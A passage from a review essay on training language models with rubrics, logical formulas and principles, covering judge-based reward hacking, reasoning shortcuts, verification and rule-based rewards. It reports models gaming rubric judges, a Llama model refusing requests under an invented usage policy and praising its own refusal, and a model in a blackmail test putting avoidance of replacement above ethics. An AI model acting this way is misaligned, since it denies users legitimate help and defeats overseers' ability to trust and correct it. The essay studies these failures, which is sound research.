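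The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what the weighted sum rewarded. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop the advice, add a medical term and still receive a higher reward.

Joining criteria with "and" changes this incentive. If the criteria are independent, the expected gain from satisfying one of them is the group's weight multiplied by the probability that all the others hold. For example, if the model satisfies each of two criteria with probability 0.3, satisfying a third adds an expected 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the group's weight. With this grouping, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

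Strict grouping, however, can leave the model with nothing to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, all the answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets sampled in training. Their method, ProRubric, uses two to five groups and gives each a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 for appropriateness, about the same as using a single mark for the whole list.

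The paper identifies the weighted sum as the weak point, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing criteria. Its results only partly support this explanation. Changing how the marks were combined recovered between a third and two fifths of the 28-point loss in medicine, and at most 3.2 points in science. Missing criteria could explain some of the rest. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset, without a judge's scores, did much better, raising appropriateness to 66.3.

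The paper also gives a reason to be careful with judges without a rubric. In science, one such judge chose the untrained model in 1% of comparisons, and another chose it in 90%.

### Ways to limit the damage

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a shortcut that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the Qwen model's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. When they trained on medicine with the full rubric, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%.

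Leaving out about half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores rose a little more when similar criteria were left out together, so that a near-copy of a missing criterion couldn't keep rewarding the same shortcut. Leaving out 60% was slightly worse than leaving out none.

Stopping early would have worked better than dropout in science, where Sonnet's score with the full rubric peaked at 67.5% near step 200, ten points above the later average with dropout. The improvement in medicine may also be partly noise. On a 4-billion-parameter model, one dropout run averaged 26.2%, but a repeat averaged 23.1%, about the same as the 23.2% without dropout.

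Developers need a signal other than the training judge's score to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to produce those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. It tracked the panel's score closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

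In the same experiment, the untrained medical model scored about 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its prompt, roughly twice the best score that training with the weak judge produced. The model could already satisfy most of the criteria when it was told what they were. Training is still useful because nobody can write a new rubric for every question a user asks.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. One model writes an answer that gets full marks despite a serious defect, such as an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Another model revises the rubric so that the defect loses marks, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. Without the instruction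 to game the rubric, the same process reached only 72.8%. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 tests.

This method finds and fixes loopholes as the hospital could with a formula, but it searches for them automatically. It is still much easier to write a rubric that picks the better of two existing answers than one that holds up when a model keeps training against it. The method also splits each rubric into separate criteria and adds up the marks with equal weights, the arrangement that did worst in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

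### Can a judge apply the spirit of a principle?

Supporters of broad principles could blame these problems on checklists. A rubric lets a model collect points one at a time, while a judge assessing whether a message protects patients' privacy can consider the rule's purpose and ignore a stock disclaimer. Wang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite in their survey of reward hacking. They think hacking often happens because a single score compresses too much information, so explicit criteria should help.

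Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested broad standards in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their judges scored answers from 0 to 9 under general rules about following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, plus a rule against answers that try to manipulate the score. The judges were small Qwen models trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which also graded the models trained with those judges. Models trained with judges that scored answers without reasoning first showed ordinary reward hacking, and their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Models trained with judges that reasoned first got high scores from GPT-OSS-120B as well as from the judges.

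But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had earned those high scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declaring its own refusal appropriate. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The hospital's assistant could do something similar by refusing to write to the billing contractor, citing a privacy policy that doesn't exist, and praising its own caution. A judge that scores for the spirit of privacy might be especially likely to reward this.

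The result is strong evidence against the idea that a capable judge with broad rules is safe from gaming. It doesn't show that specific criteria are safer, because the main experiment did not compare broad and specific standards, and giving rubrics to the non-reasoning judges did not solve the problem.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one mark for the whole list of criteria did better than a sum of separate marks, which offers some support for overall judgement. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single mark worked best. But in both cases the judge had a detailed list of criteria, so neither result shows that a short, broad principle would do as well.

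None of these experiments varied how general the criteria were while keeping the judge and the questions the same, so there is no direct evidence on whether models exploit general or specific criteria more. The indirect evidence is mixed. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that general criteria are easier targets because they recur across many questions. For example, a model can satisfy "well-organised" by opening every answer with a bulleted list. In their medical test, dropout helped most on criteria about the content of answers and less on those about communication. But this shows where answers had become worse, which may not be where the judge was easiest to fool.

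Specific criteria can also be easy to exploit. In the editing experiment, naming a particular item raised the medical reward, but naming only the general topic did not. In science, where many criteria required a derivation or other reasoning, 195 of 300 edits that named an item left the reward unchanged. How general a criterion is may matter less than whether a model can satisfy it just by mentioning something. For example, "Mentions confidentiality" would be easy for the hospital's model to exploit, while the broader criterion "A stranger could not work out who the patient is" would probably be harder.

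## Finding out which rule a model has learned

People who train a model on a readable rule may still be unable to tell which rule it has learned. Suppose the hospital trains its network to keep messages with patients' names inside the building, and the network instead learns the simpler rule of never sending any messages outside. It never breaks the hospital's rule, so its logical loss is close to zero, and a judge looking for leaked names would give it full marks. Staff would soon notice that none of their outside messages were arriving, but they might take months to notice a narrower ban, such as one on outside messages in Portuguese.

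Several tools could reveal the ban before the network was deployed, but most would do so only if someone asked the right question.

### What is left of the formula

A network trained with semantic loss keeps no logical step that people can inspect. In November 2026, Marra and colleagues gave this as a reason to keep the logic in a separate layer that runs whenever the model does. In the hospital's case, the network would supply the value of Name, and a short program would send a message outside if the sender had addressed it there and it contained no name.

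Such a system could impose the ban only by detecting a name in every message. Its record for a lunch invitation would read "kept inside because Name is true", and anyone who looked at the invitation would see the mistake. They could also set Name to false, see the message go out, and use the correction for further training. Marra and colleagues consider such systems interpretable by design, as long as the reasoning is short enough to follow and the symbols have their intended meanings.

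They add that explanations may be optional where people already trust a model enough. For a trained rule, this seems to get the order wrong, because inspecting the rule is one of the better ways to build that trust.

### Querying a logic tensor network

A logic tensor network lies somewhere in between, because engineers can still query its learned predicates after training.

Suppose the network that learned the ban is given two messages that contain names and two lunch invitations. It gives Name a value of 0.9 for the first two and 0.1 for the others, and gives External a value of 0.02 for all four. With the product rules and p = 2, "if a message contains a name, it stays inside" has a truth value of 0.99, and "no message goes outside" has a truth value of 0.98. An engineer who queried only the hospital's rule would see no problem. Querying "every lunch invitation goes outside" would reveal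 it, because that statement has a truth value of 0.02.

Badreddine and colleagues demonstrated such queries on 200 examples of crabs, each described by five body measurements. The training rules included "no crab is both blue and orange" and "no crab is both male and female". During training, they also queried three formulas that were not among the rules. The truth value of "if a crab is blue, it is not orange" rose, while the truth values of "if a crab is blue, it is orange" and "if a crab is blue, it is male" fell. The first result is unsurprising because the formula restates a training rule. The third is more informative because the rules don't determine the answer, so the network had to learn it from the data. For these queries they used a stricter average, with p = 5 instead of 2.

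A query takes just one pass through the data, but its result covers only the objects supplied and depends on the network's own predicates. If the network had stopped recognising names, the hospital's rule would again score close to 1.

### Checking the predicates against labels

Engineers can detect that failure with a confusion matrix, a table with the true values of a predicate down the side and the network's values along the top. Suppose a clerk has labelled 100 messages, 40 of which should go outside. All 100 would be in the "inside" column of the matrix for External, so the ban would be obvious, while the matrix for Name could be perfect. If the network had instead learned to ignore names, the errors would appear in the matrix for Name.

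Large matrices are hard to read, so Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, also compute a single number called concept collapse, 1 − u/m. Here m is the number of possible combinations of concepts, and u is the number of those combinations that the network ever predicts. In the traffic example, a network that reports pedestrians as red lights, and never reports a pedestrian, uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that swaps red lights and pedestrians uses all four and has a collapse of zero, even though it is wrong about both. Marconato and colleagues warn in their survey that the measure can miss such errors. In the benchmark, logic tensor networks had a collapse of 0.00 but a concept score of only 0.35 on a task about patterns of coloured shapes.

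The benchmark also includes simulated driving scenes, which let the researchers change the traffic rule after training. Under the new rule, an emergency vehicle may cross red lights. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs.

| System | Original actions | Concepts | Actions under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic tensor network | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
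| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The concept bottleneck predicts named concepts, some learned from labels, and then combines them using learned weights. CLIP is a pretrained image model. Every system did worse under the new rule, as the theory of reasoning shortcuts predicts. But the system with the best concept scores scored lowest under the new rule, and the one with the worst concept scores scored highest. The systems differ in many other ways, and the bottleneck was also weak at the original task. Still, an average over about twenty concepts can hide confusion between red lights and pedestrians, the one that matters for an ambulance, so engineers should check the full confusion matrices for those two concepts.

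All of this requires labelled concepts. Without them, engineers can still check whether several trained networks disagree, but Marconato and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't rule out shortcuts. The hospital's networks might all learn the ban because it is the easiest rule to learn. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) found a hint of such a preference for simplicity. On a task about whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, the models tended to merge different digits into one concept.

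### Counting what the training data allow

Another approach is to count, before training, the unintended solutions that would fit the data equally well. The benchmark includes a program for this called countrss. It builds a logical formula that is true when an interpretation of the concepts gives every training example the right label, then uses a solver to count the solutions.

Suppose a network reads three images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is true if all three are 1. The network might take the images in any of 3! = 6 orders, and read each one correctly, read it backwards, always report 0 or always report 1. That gives 6 × 4³ = 384 possible readings. If the training data cover every combination of 0s and 1s, the program finds that 6 readings fit the labels. If the label is instead whether the number of 1s is odd, 24 fit. Bortolotti and colleagues call all of these shortcuts,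 but each total includes the intended reading, so there are 5 shortcuts in the first case and 23 in the second. With a single training example, between 48 and 336 readings fit, depending on the formula and the example.

The program handles every task in the benchmark except the one based on real driving photographs, although for harder tasks it can only approximate the count. It also assumes that the network processes each object separately. The solver-based check by Takemura and colleagues addresses a simpler problem, testing whether any alternative exists. They also prove that a task has a shortcut if swapping two concepts in the intended solution still satisfies every constraint. This gives a quick but partial check, because a task that passes may still have a shortcut involving a longer cycle of swaps.

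Both tools take the rule as given and look for wrong meanings of its predicates. The hospital's ban is a different kind of error because the network has learned a different rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability* extends the count to models that learn the concepts and the rule together, and calls their errors "joint reasoning shortcuts".

The hospital's case has only 16 possible solutions, because a network can map whether a name is present to its Name value in four ways, and map that value to "inside" or "outside" in four ways. If every training message contains a name and stays inside, 8 of the 16 fit, and several of those amount to the ban. Adding one lunch invitation that contains no name and is labeled "outside" leaves 2. One is the intended solution, and the other reverses both the Name value and the rule, so it gives a wrong explanation for every correct decision.

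Such a count shows how many solutions the task leaves open to an ideal network that fits every label, but it can't show which of them a particular network has learned.

### Proving a rule over a region of inputs

Testing a network on a million inputs doesn't show what it will do on an input that wasn't tested. Formal verification tries to cover every input in a region at once. A verifier such as Marabou represents the network's calculations as a system of mathematical constraints and searches the region for an input that violates the formula. This can produce either a counterexample or a proof that none exists in the region.

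Ordinary networks rarely pass. Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, describe the usual response as a loop: train the network on the formula, try to verify it, and train again if that fails. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, used the same formula for both steps. In training, they minimise

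prediction loss + λ × (the largest logical loss within ε of the training image),

where λ is a weight and "within ε" means that no pixel changes by more than ε. They approximate the largest loss much as DL2 does, by searching for a bad image near the original. The verifier then has to rule out every bad image in that region, including those the search missed.

Their logic gives truer statements lower scores. The strictest way to score "a and b" is to take the higher, or worse, of their scores, but then only the worse part has a nonzero slope, so training ignores the other. They instead use (1/p) ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ), which approaches the worse score as p grows. With a = −1, b = 2 and p = 1, the result is 2.05, with slopes of 0.05 for a and 0.95 for b, so training works mostly on b but still takes a into account.

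One rule was that small changes to an image must not change its classification. For networks trained with the new logic, the verifier proved compliance in the region surrounding 46.0% of test images of handwritten digits and 23.2% of test images of clothing. Networks trained with DL2 reached at most 10.4%, and those trained with fuzzy logics or no logic got 0%. For a rule against confusing clothing with footwear, the rates were 97.4% for the new logic and 31.0% for DL2. The 46.0% had a spread of 23.2 points either way, so a developer couldn't count on it for any one network. A network that scores 0% can still classify the test images themselves very accurately, because one violation is enough for the region around a test image to fail.

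These results show that a low training loss proves little about which rule a model has learned. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) says that for the loss to serve as evidence, the logic should be sound (a low loss guarantees the rule) and complete (a network that obeys the rule gets a low loss). Even with a sound logic, the guarantee holds only for the inputs on which the loss was computed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls training on logical losses the weakest form of training for a property. Certified training gives stronger guarantees but usually handles a narrower range of properties.

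Verification would do little to reveal the ban if the hospital verified only its written rule. The network keeps everything inside, so the verifier could correctly certify that it never sends out a name. The hospital would also have to verify a second requirement, such as "a message with no name, addressed outside, goes outside", for which the verifier would return a counterexample.

It would also have to define the region. For a small image, "every pixel within ε" is a reasonable definition. For a message, nobody knows which region of numbers contains all the ways to mention Mr Osei. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that language and control systems may need more flexible regions than these cubes, and replaces them with boxes whose sides can have different lengths. Its case study is a drone controller, where engineers at least know what each number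 measures. A box around one message would still contain many points that correspond to no message and would miss most paraphrases.

### Testing a model principle by principle

Developers who train models on principles mostly study behaviour. OpenAI, for example, measures how often its models comply with its Model Spec. A single compliance rate doesn't show which parts of a document a model has learned, so *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested principles one at a time.

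Researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on 11,230 conversations, choosing the better response in each according to a principle drawn at random from 58 in an Anthropic constitution. They trained a second copy on only 15 of the principles, picked for being stable and not redundant. Each model then answered 300 test requests, and a separate Llama-3-8B compared its answers with the starting model's under each principle. A win rate of 0.5 means training made no difference. With 300 comparisons, chance can shift a rate by about 0.06.

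| Principle | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 | Among the 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression | 0.627 | 0.633 | yes |
| Caution with medical advice | 0.620 | 0.633 | no |
| Aversion to power | 0.577 | 0.600 | no |
| Respect for human rights | 0.343 | 0.307 | no |
| Humanity first | 0.247 | 0.243 | yes |
| Ethical sensitivity | 0.233 | 0.210 | yes |
| All 58 principles | 0.455 | 0.459 | – |

On average, this judge rated the answers slightly worse by the constitution's own standards after training on the constitution. But the first model outscored the starting model on separate safety tests, by 0.580 to 0.447 for resisting jailbreaks and 0.700 to 0.493 for refusing misuse.

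Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models follow specific prohibitions better than broad positive ideals. Consistent with this, eight of the ten highest-scoring principles are prohibitions and eight of the ten lowest are positive. But four of the top ten are nearly identical principles about cultural sensitivity, and the lowest-scoring principle is one they classify as a prohibition.

The last two columns suggest another explanation. The second model did well on the principle about medical advice, which it never trained on, and badly on the one about ethical sensitivity, which it did train on. Whether a principle was in the training data seems to have made hardly any difference. Both models may simply have learned to be cautious, rather than learning 58 rules or even 15. That would improve the scores for avoiding aggression and lower those for friendliness.

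The method has clear limits. Win rates compare a model with its starting point, so a rate of 0.5 could mean that both always follow a principle or that neither does. The judge is also a small model, and Zhang and colleagues found that even strong judges disagreed considerably about compliance with the Model Spec. But a varied set of principles would be good at detecting that a network had learned the hospital's ban. A network that sends nothing out would have a high win rate under "protect patients' privacy" and a low one under "help staff communicate with people outside", so a hospital that tested only the first principle would miss the problem.

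### Recovering principles from choices

The reverse approach starts from a model's choices and looks for principles that would explain them. Kyrychenko and colleagues credit Findeis and colleagues with formulating this problem for preference data as "inverse" Constitutional AI. One method is to list candidate principles, apply each to the same pairs of responses, and see which best reproduces the model's choices.

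*C3AI* includes a large test of this kind, although its purpose was to select principles for training. The researchers had Llama-3-8B apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two responses. On average, the principles matched people's choices 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best overall, about caring for those close to you, matched 62.5%. On conversations where people wanted helpful answers, "choose the response that provides the better answer" reached 68.5%, but that principle doesn't explain what makes an answer better. No single principle came close to explaining the choices, though a stronger model might have applied the principles more accurately.

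Many of the principles were also hard to tell apart because they tended to lead to the same choice of response. A statistical analysis of these overlaps sorted the principles into six groups and cut the list from 185 to 14. Such overlap is a serious problem when trying to identify a learned rule. Suppose the hospital has 100 pairs of drafts, and in 95 of them one draft sends a name outside while the other keeps everything inside. "Prefer drafts that don't send names outside" and "prefer drafts that stay inside" explain those 95 choices equally well. Only the other five pairs, in which neither draft contains a name, can distinguish the two rules.

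The result also depends on whose choices the data record. Preferences used for training reveal the training signal, but the model may have learned a different rule from it. To study the learned rule, the hospital would have to collect the trained model's own choices, including on pairs for which the likely rules imply different choices.

### Asking the model

It's much easier to ask a language model which rule it follows. Kutasov and colleagues asked Claude models factual questions about Anthropic's constitution and open-ended questions about their values, and compared the answers with how often the models blackmailed someone in a staged test. Experimental models with better factual recall also tended to give better open-ended answers and blackmail less often. They take this as a sign that the models had to some extent absorbed the content, not just memorised it.

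That is encouraging, but the correlation is between models trained on different amounts of material. More documents could improve recall and behaviour separately, so a model's answers might still be a poor guide to how it behaves. Reinforcement learning, for example, improved factual recall without improving the open-ended answers. The models also answered differently when asked "what do you think?" and "what does Claude think?" This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues see it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character described in training.

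The hospital could make the same comparison. Its assistant might correctly state the policy on patients' names when asked what the hospital's assistant does, but describe different behavior when asked what it would do with a particular lunch invitation. A model that had learned the ban could also answer both questions correctly and still keep the invitation inside. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found models that stated motivations they did not act on, and the Llama model that Liu and colleagues trained justified its refusals with a policy it had invented.

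### Reading the reasoning

A model's written reasoning about a specific case gives more detail than a general statement of its values. In the blackmail test, Kutasov and colleagues quote an untreated model that calls blackmail an "ethical gray area" and decides that avoiding replacement matters more. After training on advice about ethical dilemmas, a model considers five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles, and complies with its replacement. An auditor can learn a lot from such passages, including which excuses a model accepts.

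It is harder to establish whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the decision. In De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment with boxed answers, an irrelevant sentence produced much of the same effect as a stated rule, which suggests that the words before a decision can affect it for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Training can also improve the reasoning a model states without changing how it decides. The ethical reasoning in Anthropic's advice data was the explanation the model gives to users, because the researchers had turned off its private reasoning.

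An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the thing it mentions. Suppose the hospital's assistant writes, "This message names a patient, so I will keep it inside." The auditor can delete the name and run the message again. If the assistant still keeps the message inside, now citing an appointment, and gives yet another reason once the appointment is deleted, the stated reasons aren't determining its decision. This test takes many runs because language models vary from one attempt to the next, and each edit must leave the rest of the message unchanged. By contrast, the record from an explicit logic layer is faithful to the logical step by construction.

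### Looking inside the network

Interpretability tools examine the network's internal numbers, so they don't depend on what the model writes. A probe, for example, looks for a pattern in those numbers that separates inputs with some property from inputs without it. Marra and colleagues also mention the more ambitious approaches of identifying the circuits that carry out a computation and training a replacement model that is easier to follow.

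The driving benchmark gives a rough idea of how well probing works. For the ordinary network and the one using CLIP, Bortolotti and colleagues recovered the concepts with TCAV, a method that finds a direction in a network's internal numbers for each concept. The recovered concepts scored only 0.44 and 0.43, although the networks scored 0.93 and 0.90 on choosing the right actions. On the coloured shapes, the network using CLIP scored 0.99 on labels and 0.32 on concepts. These networks may have made good decisions without using the concepts people would use, or TCAV may have failed to find those concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that TCAV can add noise, so the scores don't show which explanation is right. The scores also come from image networks with known concepts, and finding "identifies a patient" inside a large language model is likely to be harder.

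Finding a concept in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A network that had learned the ban might still represent names clearly because of its pretraining. An auditor who found that representation might conclude that the network had learned the rule about names. The auditor could correct this mistake by switching the representation off, because a network that had learned the ban would still keep a message with a name inside.

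### Small questions with exact answers, and large ones without

When Marabou verifies a rule around an image, it proves that no image in that region breaks the rule, so further testing there can't improve on the result. Behavioural tests give weaker evidence. If 300 independent tests find no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For a hospital that sends a million messages a year, that would mean up to 10,000 failures. The 1% figure also assumes that future messages resemble the test messages. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in none of Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail-style tests, but they say this is no guarantee for other situations, and that their audits can't yet rule out cases in which the model would choose catastrophic action.

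The exact tools give certain results but cover very little. The proofs cover tiny changes to small images, and the counts cover a handful of concepts whose intended meanings someone has already written down. A judge can test in an afternoon, with some errors, whether a model protects privacy when a colleague asks for gossip about a patient, but none of the exact tools can test this.

The behavioural tests work for either method, since anyone can give a logic-trained network a batch of lunch invitations and count how many go out. The exact tools are harder to transfer because they need predicates with definite values, and a language model trained on principles doesn't come with any. Developers can supply a few by asking the model yes-or-no questions, as Calanzone and colleagues did with their facts about plants and animals, and then checking the answers against a formula. That would work for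 "does this message contain a patient's name?" But the model's answer may be unrelated to what it does when it writes the email, so the hospital would have to test separately whether the two are connected.

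## Methods that combine formulas with language models

A language model can answer the yes-or-no questions in a formula, and an ordinary program can combine the answers. For the hospital's rule, the model would read a finished message and check whether it contains a patient's name and whether it is addressed outside the hospital. The program would then apply Name → ¬External and turn the result into a score or a preference for training another model.

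This arrangement removes a weakness from each method. The network in training can no longer lower its penalty by ceasing to recognise names, because a separate, frozen model supplies the predicates. That model also learned in pretraining roughly what a name is, which removes the usual source of reasoning shortcuts. A program that combines separate answers can't give full credit when only half of an "A and B" criterion is met, a mistake the judges studied by Mahmoud and colleagues often made.

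The language model can still answer a question wrongly, and the model being trained may learn to write messages that cause these errors. The formula can also omit something the hospital cares about.

### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI used an early version of this design to teach chat models when and how to refuse requests. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They chose this approach because they had observed that language models classify single statements more accurately than they apply a long policy. Rules then ranked responses by which statements were true of them. For a request the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal was ideal, one that criticised the user was worse, and an answer with the forbidden content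 was unacceptable.

A language model called the grader outputs "yes" or "no" for each statement, and its probability of "yes" becomes the statement's truth value. Multiplying these values gives a score for each class of response. Suppose an ideal refusal only had to refuse and avoid judgmental language, and the grader gave these statements 0.9 and 0.8. The response would score 0.72 for "ideal" before the class scores are rescaled to add up to 1. Like semantic loss, this multiplication treats the statements as independent.

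The reward is

R = R₀ + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R₀ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, each φᵢ is a truth value or class score, and wᵢ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and used the rules to rank them. They then minimised

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

over pairs of responses. If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and it reaches zero once the gap is 1. The rules therefore determine the ranking that the weights have to reproduce, but the reward itself is a sum. A response that breaks a rule can make up for it by scoring highly on helpfulness, so this is a soft constraint.

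The researchers compared three models, two with safety training and one without, by rating their responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | No unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based reward gave the best balance, though the model with no safety training was only 1.3 points behind. The improvement was clearer on unsafe prompts from WildChat, where the share of responses without unsafe content rose from 69% to 96%. The model trained on human labels reached 99.8% there. The human labels initially contained too few examples of bad refusals, a flaw unrelated to the choice between people and rules, and the first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the test.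 The table shows results from after the researchers corrected the data.

The method depends heavily on the grader. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

### Symbolic Preference Labeling

Fitted weights make it hard to say why one response was preferred to another. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) replace them with fixed rules in Symbolic Preference Labeling, a method presented in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model fills in ten attributes. Six describe the request: its topic, whether it is framed as study, history, or fiction, whether it asks for a specific method, and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. The other four record whether the response refuses, gives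 useful information, adds caveats, or points to sources of help.

Eight rules turn the attributes into one of five verdicts, ranked from 4 (best) to 0 (worst). A topic is "sensitive" if it belongs to one of eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm, or chemistry and biology. A request is "framed" if it mentions study, history or fiction in the required way. It is "operational" if it asks for a method or steps.

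| Request | Response | Verdict | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Informs | Helpful compliance | 4 |
| Benign topic | Refuses | Unjustified refusal | 1 |
| Sensitive, framed, not operational | Informs | Helpful compliance | 4 |
| Sensitive, framed, not operational | Refuses | Unjustified refusal | 1 |
| Sensitive, operational | Informs | Harmful compliance | 0 |
| Sensitive, operational | Refuses | Justified refusal | 3 |
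| Self-harm, unless framed and not operational | Refuses and points to help | Justified refusal | 3 |
| Any | Neither refuses nor informs | Partial compliance | 2 |

Suppose someone writes, "For my nursing course, how could a caller find out which ward a patient is on?" One response declines, and the other suggests posing as a relative. The request is sensitive because it concerns privacy, and operational because it asks for a method. The refusal ranks 3 and the informative response 0, so the program marks the refusal as preferred. Mentioning a nursing course doesn't change the result, because framing doesn't excuse an operational request.

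If the language model failed to notice that the request asks for a method, the refusal would rank 1 and the advice about posing as a relative would rank 4, so one wrong attribute would reverse the label. The program stores the attributes, the rule it applied to each response, and the verdicts. Lyu and Rahmani call this record a recorded derivation. An auditor could use it to find and correct the mistake, then recompute the label without running the language model again, whereas with an ordinary judge the auditor could only ask for another verdict.

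Lyu and Rahmani also used a solver to prove that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. Of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes, 476 fall under no rule, and some of these would matter to a hospital. One example is the question "What does insulin do?" Under the paper's definitions, biology is a sensitive topic, ordinary curiosity doesn't count as study, and the question isn't a request for a method. Neither an answer nor a refusal would get a verdict, so the pair would produce no training label. Developers can find such gaps in a set of formulas before training, which is much harder with a principle.

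The solver can't check whether the language model fills in the attributes correctly. On 200 prompts that six people had also labelled, the model returned usable output for 192 (96%). All eight failures were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful requests about self-harm, a failure rate of 36% on one of the most sensitive kinds of request. In those eight cases, the model responded with refusals and offers of support instead of filling in the form.

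Where the output was usable, the model matched the majority view of six people on 94% of prompts for "asks for a specific method" but only 76% for "asks for step-by-step instructions". All 43 errors on step-by-step instructions were false alarms, each of which causes a request to be classed as operational. The model matched the majority on 78% of prompts for study framing, where the six people often disagreed. Nobody checked the four response attributes in this way. When Lyu and Rahmani had two other language models supply the request attributes, about a tenth of the training labels reversed with either model.

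They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 465 labelled pairs using direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Averaged over five runs, the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones fell from 45.19% to 40.82%. The rate for toxic prompts fell from 86.11% to 84.98%. A program counted refusals by searching the first 400 characters of each response for stock phrases, so these figures don't show whether the other answers were useful or safe.

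### The same rules in logic and in English

Lyu and Rahmani also compared formulas with principles almost directly. They gave the same Llama model the eight rules as English sentences and had it judge each response in one step. They then trained Gemma on 443 of the pairs, with labels from either the judge or the program. The third row of the table is for an earlier version of the program's labels, for which Llama reread the request with each response.

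| Labels | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Judge with the rules in English | 45.58% | 84.76% |
| Program, request read again with each response | 44.61% | 85.07% |
| Program, request read once | 40.47% | 85.01% |

The model trained on the program's labels refused harmless prompts less often than the one trained on the judge's labels, by 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5). The difference on toxic prompts was too small to detect.

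Most of this improvement seems to come from fixing one interpretation of the request before comparing the responses, rather than from the logic. The version in the third row used the same eight rules and the same program, but its advantage over the judge was only about one point. In that version, Llama could interpret a single request in two different ways, and it did so in 291 of the 481 pairs originally selected. A judge could also fix its interpretation by writing it down and using it for both responses. Lyu and Rahmani caution that the two versions also used different instructions for assigning the attributes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the request once.

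The judge preferred a response that it classed as helpful or partial compliance in 432 of the 443 pairs, compared with 359 for the program. This makes it more puzzling that the model trained on the judge's labels refused more than the one trained on the program's. Perhaps the program's labels taught Gemma something about which requests to refuse, but then it is odd that refusals of toxic prompts hardly differed between the two models.

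Lyu and Rahmani conclude that their experiment doesn't estimate a general difference between rules and judges. They chose the pairs from those the program had labelled, planned the comparison after seeing their main results, and trained only one kind of model. The judge also received the rules without the detailed definitions of the attributes.

### Checking rules that cover many steps

The evidence for letting a program do the logic is stronger for rules about sequences of events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) studied how to check whether an AI agent's log complies with such rules in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, but they didn't train any model on the results.

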